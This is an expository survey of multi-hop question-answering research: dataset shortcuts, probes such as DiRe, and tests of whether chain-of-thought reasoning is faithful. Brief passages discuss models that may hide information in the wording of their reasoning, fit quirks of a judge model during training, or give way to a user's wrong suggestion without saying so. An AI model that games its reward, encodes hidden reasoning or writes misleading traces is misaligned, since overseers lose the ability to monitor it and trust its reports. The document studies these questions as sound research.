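A model that can't combine information across paragraphs offers a simple test of whether questions allow disconnected reasoning. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built one from BERT. It reads the question with one paragraph at a time and produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA's development questions, while the best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on the hidden test questions.

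The model's F1 was still 52.1 when Min and colleagues removed most of the question, keeping only the five words starting with the question word ("What government position was held").

They also tested graduate students on 200 questions with a bridge entity. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4. Others, who didn't see the paragraph for the first hop, had 82.1. Min and colleagues then examined 100 such questions to see why one paragraph was so often enough:

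| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught, with several universities in the text |
| Only one paragraph offers the right kind of answer | 35% | The Corliss Archer question |
| Part of the question is enough | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, who is also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
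| Asks for a single fact | 8% | The release date of an album |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The Corliss Archer question is in the second group because only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government post. If the text were all of Wikipedia, many actresses would fit that description, and the film would be needed to identify the right one. So whether a question needs two hops depends on both its wording and the text supplied with it.

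Chen and Durrett's test, in which a model scores each sentence separately, gave a similar result for WikiHop. The model found a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% for a random pick. Chen and Durrett warn that such figures can be too high, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model doesn't have to choose between them. But another of their models chose from WikiHop's answer options without reading any documents and was right 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. The options can reveal the answer, as in one question that asks for a person's employer and has only one organisation among its options.

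Ho and colleagues tested 2WikiMultiHopQA with a single-hop BERT model. The model's F1 was 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA, which they take as a sign that many of their questions need several hops. But their multi-hop baseline also had lower answer scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so some of the difference may only mean that the questions are harder.

All these results show that a shortcut exists. They don't show that a model able to read everything together takes it.

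### Planting a second answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this by adding text that makes the shortcut ambiguous. In 26 of 50 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity, they found that a reader could locate the answer by matching words. One question asks where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai, but no distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can simply look for that word. They construct a misleading paragraph as follows:

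1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Change the answer, here from Mumbai to Delhi.
3. Replace the bridge entity with an unrelated title, here "Valencia Street Circuit", so that the copy no longer answers the question.
4. Add a genuine paragraph with that title, so that an unfamiliar title doesn't give the copy away.

A model that connects Warrier to Tata should ignore the planted copy. Adding four such copies for each paragraph containing the answer lowered a standard HotpotQA model's exact-match score from 42.3 to 26.7. When a right answer became wrong, the new answer overlapped with a planted copy 96% of the time. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found none in which the planted answer was also correct.

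The same network's score fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0, when it was also trained to mark the supporting facts. Learning to find the evidence seems to have made the model depend less on matching words, even though it didn't have to take its answer from the sentences it marked.

Jiang and Bansal give the Corliss Archer question as an example that is harder to shortcut, because "what government position" contains few words to match. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' classification. The wording doesn't lead straight to sentence 3, but the ten paragraphs happen to contain only one suitable woman.

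Training on planted paragraphs as well raised the standard model's exact match on the altered texts from 26.7 to 37.7. The version that also learned to mark supporting facts reached 44.7. These gains are not enough to show that the models learned to connect paragraphs, because a model that can't connect them can also recover after retraining. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with real paragraphs that their single-paragraph model mistook for the source of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on distractors of this kind raised it to 60.1. The model must have found other cues, though Jiang and Bansal's copies may leave fewer of them.

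### Supplying the whole chain

If a model uses the link between two passages, it should do better with both passages than with the last one alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, tested this on HotpotQA, leaving out comparison questions. They ordered each pair of supporting passages mainly by which one contains the answer, and trained and tested each model separately on three kinds of input. The table shows answer F1.

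| Model | Answer passage only | Both passages in order | Both in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline | 70.00 | 70.75 | 69.80 |
| BERT | 77.86 | 79.15 | 75.27 |
| BERT with co-matching | not reported | 80.77 | not reported |

Adding the first passage raised BERT's F1 by only 1.3 points. When the two passages were in random order, BERT did worse than with the answer passage alone, presumably because the order no longer indicated which one contained the answer. Adding a co-matching layer, which compares the answer passage with the question and with the first passage and then combines the results, raised F1 by another 1.6 points.

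Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-hop reasoning is necessary in their setting, since a model designed to use the chain does better with it. "Necessary" is too strong, because BERT reached nearly 78 without the first passage. The results show that this passage helps with a small share of the questions. The evidence that its content is what helps is stronger for the HotpotQA baseline than for BERT. With co-matching, the baseline reached 74.26 from the ordered passages but only 70.23 from two copies of the answer passage, so the extra layer alone made little difference. Wang and colleagues report no such control for BERT.

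They also conclude that existing models don't make full use of the chain. Co-matching supports this, since it extracts more from the same passages. For BERT, though, the gain shrinks to 1.3 points over a version with a marker between the passages (79.49).

The design also leaves out much of what a first hop is for. In the Corliss Archer example, sentence 1 mainly serves to direct the model to the paragraph on Temple. If the experimenter supplies only that paragraph, the model no longer has to find it. The small gains therefore show that the first passage adds little to reading the second, but not whether it would help a model choose the second passage from ten.

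### The DiRe probe

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the DiRe probe, which estimates how much of a model's score it could get by disconnected reasoning. In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. A model should use the year from the first fact to select the second. But if only one sentence in the text gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

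For a question with two supporting facts, the probe works like this:

1. Run the model on the full text and score its answer.
2. Remove the fact about the Cold War, leave everything else in place, and run the model again.
3. Put that fact back, remove the one about India, and run the model a third time.
4. Take whichever of the last two answers the model was more confident in. To test how it identifies supporting facts, merge the two sets it selected.
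5. Score the combined output against the reference.

The model doesn't have both facts in either of the last two runs, so it can't use one to interpret the other. If the combined output is still right, the model didn't need to connect the facts. With three or more supporting facts, the experimenter tries every way of dividing them into two groups and keeps the highest score, because a model might connect only some of the facts.

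The part of the score that the probe attributes to disconnected reasoning is the smaller of the full-text score and the probe score, and the rest counts as connected:

connected = full − min(full, probe)

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a question with the full text and 0.7 on the probe. Then 0.7 counts as disconnected and the remaining 0.2 as connected. If the probe score were 0.95, the smaller score would be 0.9, so all of it would count as disconnected and nothing as connected. Taking the smaller score for each question keeps a lucky probe answer from counting when the model got the question wrong with the full text.

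On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9, of which only 17.5 points counted as connected. A much simpler, older network scored about 60, with nearly the same number of connected points. On a score that combines the answer with the choice of supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead, but only three of those points were connected. Most of XLNet's apparent gain in multi-hop question answering therefore came from what a model can do without connecting facts.

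As a check, Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Nearly all of its score counted as disconnected, as it should. They also repeated the main test after training the models briefly on 1% or 5% of the shortened texts, to make such texts more familiar. The results hardly changed.

Trivedi and colleagues describe the 17.5 points as what XLNet obtains by connecting facts. Strictly, the probe shows only that XLNet can get the other 54.4 points without connecting them. It may still have connected them in the original run, just as a model may have used a sentence even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. The 17.5 points are also in some doubt, because some of them probably come from comparison questions. These make up about a fifth of HotpotQA and usually require comparing two facts, not using one to find the other.

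The probe's results for supporting facts are more relevant to reasoning chains. After XLNet was trained on the shortened texts, its merged selections scored an F1 of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. Yang and colleagues' original baseline, which read all the paragraphs together, scored 66.7 for sentences. A system can thus do well on the usual measure of explanation quality with output that would look like a chain, even if it found each sentence separately and never linked them.

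Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can be unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. A model that had learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947 could match that year to the one in the sentence about India and answer correctly. It would have connected a fact from training with one from the text, but the probe would count its answer as disconnected because the model could still give it with the Cold War sentence removed. This was a smaller problem for XLNet than it would be for a current language model, which has learned the date of nearly every event in such a question.

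### Asking whether the text is sufficient

A model that doesn't connect facts can't reliably detect when one is missing. If the Cold War sentence is removed, the model may use a sentence about another war, even though that war began in 1950 rather than 1947. Trivedi and colleagues use this weakness to make a harder test. They turn each HotpotQA question into three nine-paragraph versions, one without the first supporting paragraph, one without the second, and one without an unrelated paragraph. The model has to classify the text of each version as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three classifications are right.

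When trained to use disconnected reasoning, XLNet could reach an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions but only 40.7 on the new test. Part of this drop could come from having to be right three times, so Trivedi and colleagues also tried three versions that each lacked only an unrelated paragraph. Requiring three correct answers there made almost no difference. They also had people check whether distractors could replace a missing supporting paragraph, which was true in only 2 of 115 cases.

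The figure of 40.7 is still high. A model can sometimes judge sufficiency by checking separately whether the text mentions the Cold War and whether it mentions independence. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the test is fairer to models with background knowledge, because a model that connects facts will be better at detecting what is missing. That seems right if the model separates the information in the text from what it learned in training. But a model that learned the missing date in training might label the text sufficient and get no credit for a correct answer.

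### Training against the shortcut

In Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, the authors try to remove disconnected reasoning in training without changing the questions. Let q be the question, s one paragraph and c all the others. The network F makes a prediction from the full text and from two altered texts. In one, paragraphs from other questions (c*) replace c. In the other, a corrupted copy (s*), with some of its words replaced at random, takes the place of s. Training fits the following sum to the correct labels:

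F(q, s, c*) + F(q, s*, c) + F(q, s, c) − C

C is a learned constant that represents a guess. The first two terms are meant to account for what the network can predict from one side alone, so that the third learns what requires both. Nothing guarantees this division, because one network computes all three terms.

The table shows F1 on HotpotQA before and after the change in training. Lower probe scores mean less disconnected reasoning. DFGN and HGN are networks that represent the text as a graph.

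| Network | Answers, full text | Answers, probe | Sentences, full text | Sentences, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 83.8 → 82.8 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 86.6 → 86.6 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 83.8 → 85.4 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 81.4 → 83.5 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

The clearest success is BERT's sentence selection, where the probe score fell by 9.5 points and the full-text score by only one. The effect on answers is much less convincing. XLNet's probe score barely changed, HGN's fell along with its accuracy, and DFGN's rose by more than its accuracy did. Guo and colleagues also trained the networks on mismatched and corrupted texts, so probe scores may have fallen partly because the networks learned to respond differently to incomplete evidence, rather than because they learned to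 connect the evidence.

### Building questions that need the link

In MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues tried to write questions on which skipping to the last hop would not help a model. They suppose that a model gets any single hop right with probability p when it has the previous hop's result, and with probability r when it doesn't. A model that works through all k hops then gets the final answer with probability at most pᵏ, while one that skips to the last hop gets it with probability r, regardless of k. With p = 0.9 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is better. Adding hops makes a dataset harder for a model that connects the facts but not for one that skips to the last hop, so the dataset's designers also have to keep r low.

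One of their examples is a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel made the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect" famous. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but only one person in the text is known for a satirical novel, so r is close to p. If the question asked only for a novel and the text described three novelists, the model would have to identify the right author.

MuSiQue's designers apply this test automatically. They start with pairs of single-hop questions in which the answer to the first appears in the second. For instance, the first president of Namibia was Sam Nujoma, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Sam Nujoma. They then keep a pair only if trained models fail two tests:

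- The models mostly can't answer the second question from the text when Nujoma's name is hidden.
- They mostly can't answer the first question without any text.

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. MuSiQue also takes its distractors from paragraphs that support other questions in the collection. This matters because supporting paragraphs can look different from ordinary Wikipedia distractors. A model that was not given the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA, 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and zero on MuSiQue.

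The next table gives answer F1 for models that lack something they should need to answer the question, and for people as a comparison. For the row on divided facts, Trivedi and colleagues trained and tested a model on texts that each lacked part of the evidence, as in the DiRe probe.

| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Text only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
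| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question and text, supporting facts divided | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People with the full text | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

MuSiQue is clearly the hardest of the three to answer by shortcuts, and the filter is an important reason. When Trivedi and colleagues built a version without the filter, the single-paragraph model's F1 rose from 32.0 to 59.2.

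But MuSiQue is also harder for models that read the complete text. Under that condition, the same kind of model scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. It therefore kept about 80% of its score on both datasets when the supporting facts were divided. A model can answer far fewer questions on MuSiQue without connecting facts, but for this model, a correct answer on MuSiQue was not much better evidence that it had connected them than a correct answer on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

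Similarly, a model that read the whole text at once scored about 42 whether questions had two, three or four hops, as expected if it skipped to the last hop. A model that answered the sub-questions one by one scored 57.9 on two-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions.

A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a copy that lacks a necessary fact, and the model must recognise which copy is answerable. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, but the best model reached only 34.8.

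### Models from 2025 and 2026

Language models can still take these shortcuts. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which county the racing driver Mark Dismore was born in. Given only a paragraph on Greenfield, in Hancock County, a language model correctly answers "Hancock County". But when asked where Dismore was born, which it should need to know to find the county, it replies that the question is unanswerable.

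Newer tests are meant to prevent this by using invented names and complete false paths, as the rebuilt MuSiQue questions described earlier do. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) introduced false paths that only minor details rule out, and found that they misled language models, including GPT-4. The 2026 models in the deletion audit answered most such questions correctly.

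CRiT-QA combines both changes. Yun and colleagues replace every answer along a MuSiQue chain with an invented one, have a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs, and add one false path that branches off at each hop. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, had these exact-match scores when they made the changes one at a time:

| Text | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.1 |
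| Rewritten with invented answers | 50.9 |
| Invented answers and false paths | 47.7 |
| No text | 0 |

Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of following a text that contradicts what the model remembers. That is probably part of the cause, but the rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, and they give no human score to show how many questions remained answerable. The false paths lowered the score by only another three points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had mostly been picking an answer of the right type, several complete alternatives should have lowered it far more.

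Scores also fell as the number of hops increased. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 went from 52.8 on two-hop questions to 36.1 on four-hop ones. But CRiT-QA questions with more hops also have more false paths, so the drop could come from the difficulty of connecting more facts, of rejecting more alternatives, or both. *Omanic* (2026) provides the correct answer at every hop for 967 four-hop questions, so an evaluator can see where a model first goes wrong.

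Models released in 2026 do much better on a similar test. The three that Tao and colleagues tested scored at most about 20 points lower on rebuilt MuSiQue questions than on the originals. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 44.8 points on a subset of the same questions. The best of the three 2026 models still answered 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. Since the competing paths would often mislead a model that skipped a hop, this is good evidence that it usually connected the facts.

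On ordinary questions, the same model may still take a shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason over several steps, describes a test of reasoning inside the network. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the experimenters removed cases with a direct association between the question and the answer.

Models also differ more in this ability than ordinary benchmarks suggest. Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions with competing paths for long documents, some over half a million tokens (words or parts of words), and tested 16 models. The gap between the best and worst models was 13.9 percentage points on the original multiple-choice questions for such documents and 59.2 points on the new ones, which used the same format.

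## Chains written by language models

An extractor can only choose sentences already in the text. A language model writes its chain word by word before its answer, so it can paraphrase the text, leave parts out or add claims that are not in it. In Creswell and Shanahan's experiments, the model that wrote whole proofs often added such claims. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, or a trace.

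Written chains also lose the guarantee that comes with hard selection. With q for the question, x for the text and c for the chain, the two kinds of system choose their answers from different probabilities:

hard selection: P(answer | q, c)

written chain: P(answer | q, x, c)

The model still has access to the whole text when it writes the answer. It may first write that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer and then take "Chief of Protocol" directly from the paragraph on Temple, as it would have done without the first step.

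### PathFiD: pointing to evidence and then answering

In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) built PathFiD, a system that falls between extracting a reasoning chain and writing one. It generates a single sequence containing the title of the first passage, markers for that passage's key sentences, the same for the second passage, and then the answer. Because it identifies sentences by number, it can't misquote them.

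PathFiD encodes each passage separately, together with the question. The part of the network that writes the output can use all of these encodings at every step, including when it writes the answer. The answer can therefore come from a sentence that the path doesn't mention.

On HotpotQA, PathFiD, which writes the path, scored 65.8 exact match, compared with 64.4 for the same kind of network trained only to answer. A second version, which encodes each passage together with the one PathFiD picked first, scored 72.7. Encoding two passages together helped far more than writing the path did.

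PathFiD's answer appeared in the sentences it selected for 90.3% of questions, while the correct answer appeared in them for 95.3%. For at least 5% of questions, the system therefore selected sentences containing the correct answer but gave an answer that wasn't in them. Some of these answers may differ from the reference only in wording. Yavuz and colleagues suggest that the high overall agreement might mean the path follows the model's underlying process, but they call this evidence implicit and their method only a step in the right direction. Their caution is justified because a network could find the answer first and then choose sentences that contain it.

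### Four ways to alter written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that alter the chain and leave the question alone. Suppose a model writes that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, that Temple later became Chief of Protocol, and that this is therefore the answer. The tests would work like this:

1. Truncation: the experimenter keeps only the first sentence and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest.
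2. Inserted mistakes: the experimenter changes "Shirley Temple" to "Janet Waldo", removes everything after that sentence, and lets the model finish the reasoning and answer.
3. Paraphrase: another model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the first model writes the rest. If the original wording carried a hidden code, accuracy should fall.
4. Filler text: dots replace the chain. If they raise accuracy as much as the chain does, the benefit comes from the extra computation that a longer input allows.

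Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, none of which was multi-hop question answering. The table shows five of the eight. The middle columns give, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what share of answers changed when the experimenters cut or altered the chain, averaged over all the places where they did so.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
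|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the two science tasks, the model mostly gave the same answer with the chain as without it. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy. Filler text brought no gain, and accuracy was about the same with paraphrased chains as with the originals. Extra computation and information hidden in the chain's wording therefore don't seem to explain why reasoning helped this model.

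If the answer stays the same when the chain is truncated, the result is as ambiguous as when the answer stays the same after source evidence is deleted. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous when a mistake is added to the chain, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's internal process to check their tests against.

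*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a later version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain with three dots and classifies the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But the chain may still be faithful in that case, just as a student who can solve a problem mentally may still write down the steps accurately.

The size of the alteration also matters. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, found that paraphrases changed 16% of answers, while replacing one word with its opposite changed only 8%. The paraphrases had altered much more of the text, despite instructions to preserve its meaning, so the difference probably doesn't mean that the models relied more on wording than on truth.

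### Splitting the question

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to make answers depend more on the written steps. They compared ordinary reasoning with two ways of splitting a question. In the first, the model writes sub-questions and answers them in one continuous text. In the second, called factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate run without access to the original question. A final run receives the original question and the sub-answers.

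One example is the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The sub-answers are 1996 and 2004, so the answer is yes. If an experimenter changes 1996 to 2006, a model that relies on these sub-answers should answer no.

The HotpotQA column in the table covers 300 yes-or-no questions, which the model answered without supplied passages. The other columns are averages over four tasks. For the last column, the experimenters added a remark in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

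| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake | Sensitivity to truncation | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 87.3% | 9.6% | 10.8 | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 86.7% | 28.7% | 11.7 | 29.1 |
| Factored decomposition | 83.0% | 33.6% | 20.5 | 9.2 |

Without any written reasoning, the model scored 77.0% on HotpotQA. Factored decomposition therefore kept more than half of the gain from reasoning while making the answers much more sensitive to the steps. Keeping the sub-questions in one text barely reduced accuracy, but it made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning.

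The format may account for part of the effect of mistakes. Ordinary reasoning often repeats a fact or explains how it bears on the question, which gives the model a chance to recover from one false sentence. A bare list of two dates contains very little repetition or explanation. The final run also includes the original question, so the model can still answer from memory instead of using the list, which is easy when the question is about well-known bands.

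### When the chain contradicts the evidence

In a more recent experiment, Li, Shi and Li (2026) used questions and supporting passages from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* compares the true passages with a version that supports a false answer, such as a wrong birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a trace from one version and then answered the question when given the other. Its answer shows whether it followed the current passages or the earlier trace.

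The experimenters asked the model for the answer in two ways. In "continuation", they put the stored trace into the model's own thinking, and the model answered directly after it. In a "separate call", they gave the model the question, the trace and the passages as a new request, with further thinking switched off. The table also shows how much the trace raised accuracy when it agreed with the passages.

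| Model and dataset | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call | Follows evidence, continuation | Follows evidence, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
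| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The two arrangements would have looked much the same if the experimenters had only deleted the traces. In the first row, deleting the trace lowers the score by the same 4.7 points in both arrangements, but the model follows the evidence in 24% of conflicts in one and 78% in the other. In two of the three models, most of this gap comes from the order of the input, because a separate call puts the passages last. The developer's arrangement of the prompt therefore partly determines how much an answer depends on the trace.

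When these models continue from a trace they have written, the trace affects their answers. Removing it from Qwen3-4B changed 44.8% of the model's HotpotQA answers, while removing all the passages at the answer stage changed only 24.0%. When the experimenters replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, the four Qwen3 models answered with that title in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though the right passages were still there.

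But most of this influence comes from the trace's last line. For two Qwen3 models, the last line alone gave an exact-match score within two points of the full trace's score. If that line already states the answer, the model only has to copy it, so the answer's dependence on the trace is very weak evidence about whether the earlier steps led to the trace's conclusion. Lanham and colleagues' second test is better suited to that question, because the experimenter inserts a mistake early on and the model has to rewrite everything after it.

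The passages mattered most while the model was writing the trace. Qwen3-8B's exact match on MuSiQue was 35.0 when distractors were present throughout. It rose to 39.5 when Li and colleagues removed them only before the answer, and to 47.0 when they removed them before the trace. Letting a model reason again corrected most conflicts, but telling it to verify an old trace did not.

### Training models to write grounded traces

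Two methods from 2026 reward language models for traces that agree with the evidence. Both use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, present CRAFT. The model has to write a plan, list the documents it will use, reason with citations to those documents, and then answer. Each response can earn four rewards:

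- 1 for the correct format.
- 1 for listing exactly the annotated documents, 0.5 if the list merely overlaps with them, and 0 otherwise.
- 1 for an answer that matches the reference.
- Up to 1 from a language model acting as judge, which makes four yes-or-no checks. It asks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether it supports the answer.

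Suppose a response to the Corliss Archer question has the right format and answer but lists only the paragraph on Temple. It gets 0.5 for its list. If the judge finds the claim about the film unsupported but passes the response on the other three checks, the response gets another 0.75.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. "Consistent" is the share of traces that the judge passed as a whole.

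| Dataset and measure | Before training | Trained without the judge's reward | Full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, exact match | 35.8 | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| MuSiQue, consistent | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 56.5 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| HotpotQA, consistent | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 57.9 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, consistent | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

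Most of the improvement comes from the simpler rewards for format, documents and answers. The judge model's reward adds about two points, and the same model also scores the results. Human annotators agreed with it on 93% of individual checks, so it is a reasonable judge of consistency, but this doesn't rule out that the trained model also learned to fit quirks in this judge's scoring.

Passing the judge doesn't imply a correct answer. On MuSiQue, 83.9% of traces passed but only 53.1% of answers matched the reference exactly, so at least 30% of traces passed with an answer that didn't match. Some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently. Liu and colleagues say that CRAFT measures agreement between the trace, the evidence and the answer, and that they don't claim it recovers the model's internal computation.

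*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps and also rewards the model for declining to answer when a necessary document is missing. Let x₀ be the share of questions the model gets right before training and y₀ the share it answers wrongly. A correct response, including a justified refusal, receives a reward of y₀. Refusing an answerable question receives 0, and a wrong answer receives −x₀.

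An answer with probability p of being right therefore has a positive expected reward only if

p·y₀ − (1 − p)·x₀ > 0, or p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, was initially right on 67.8% of questions and wrong on 16.2%. At these rates, guessing would be worthwhile only above a probability of about 81%.

A separate checker compares each step with the annotated evidence. If a response did better than average, training reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports. If it did worse, training penalises only the unsupported ones. This avoids reinforcing bad steps when the model guesses the right answer, or penalising good steps when it gets the answer wrong.

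The next table shows averages over versions of the three datasets in which some questions lack a necessary document. The comparison method rewards only the final response.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 62.3% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answer given | 30.4% | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 67.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
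| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong answer given | 16.2% | 14.4% | 7.3% |

Training Qwen on MuSiQue with checks on its steps raised the share of steps that the evidence supports from 51.4% to 82.5%, while training on outcomes alone barely changed it. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the new outcome reward, which on its own cut Qwen's rate of wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. Adding the checks reduced it to 7.3%.

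FaithRL comes somewhat closer than CRAFT to testing dependence, because removing a document changes the correct response. A model that reliably refuses in such cases must be sensitive to the text, but its answer may still not depend on its trace. Neither FaithRL nor CRAFT alters a finished trace to see whether the answer changes. A model could arrive at "Chief of Protocol" first and then write a supported step for each hop, and both methods would give it full reward.

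### Combining two facts without writing the link

How likely that is depends on whether a model can connect the hops internally. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function. If r₁ maps a role to its performer and r₂ maps a person to a government post, a two-hop question asks for r₂(r₁(Corliss Archer)), and the bridge entity, r₁(Corliss Archer), is Temple. A model that gives the right answer immediately may have computed the bridge entity and then applied r₂, or it may have learned the combined relation directly. Researchers don't yet know in general which happens.

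A model may also have guessed the answer from names that often appear together in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues use an example about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could easily guess the answer, the United States, because so much text mentions it together with Johansson. They therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have occurred together in the training text.

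Another solution is to teach the model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but failed without writing it out if they had learned the facts separately. They could succeed without written reasoning when one of the two was a real fact they already knew. This is good evidence that models can combine some pairs of facts internally, but not others, since nobody had ever written down the combination.

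More recent models do this much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, from memory. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and hardly any text would mention Tesla and radon together.

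| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Newer models aren't always better at this, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. But the best of these results makes it almost certain that a current model can often answer a two-hop question without writing the middle step.

Small models often fail at two-hop questions even when the text contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a short text with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The models had to give a birth year that takes two hops to find. Guessing among the three years gets 33.3%, and most of the models did no better, although they had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on up to a trillion tokens. The largest models of the standard design reached about 50%, but adding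 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

A model can also identify the bridge entity correctly in the first hop but not use it in later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of networks' internal states in which this often happened. If it happened with Corliss Archer, a probe of the network could find Temple's name even though the model had not used it to reach the answer.

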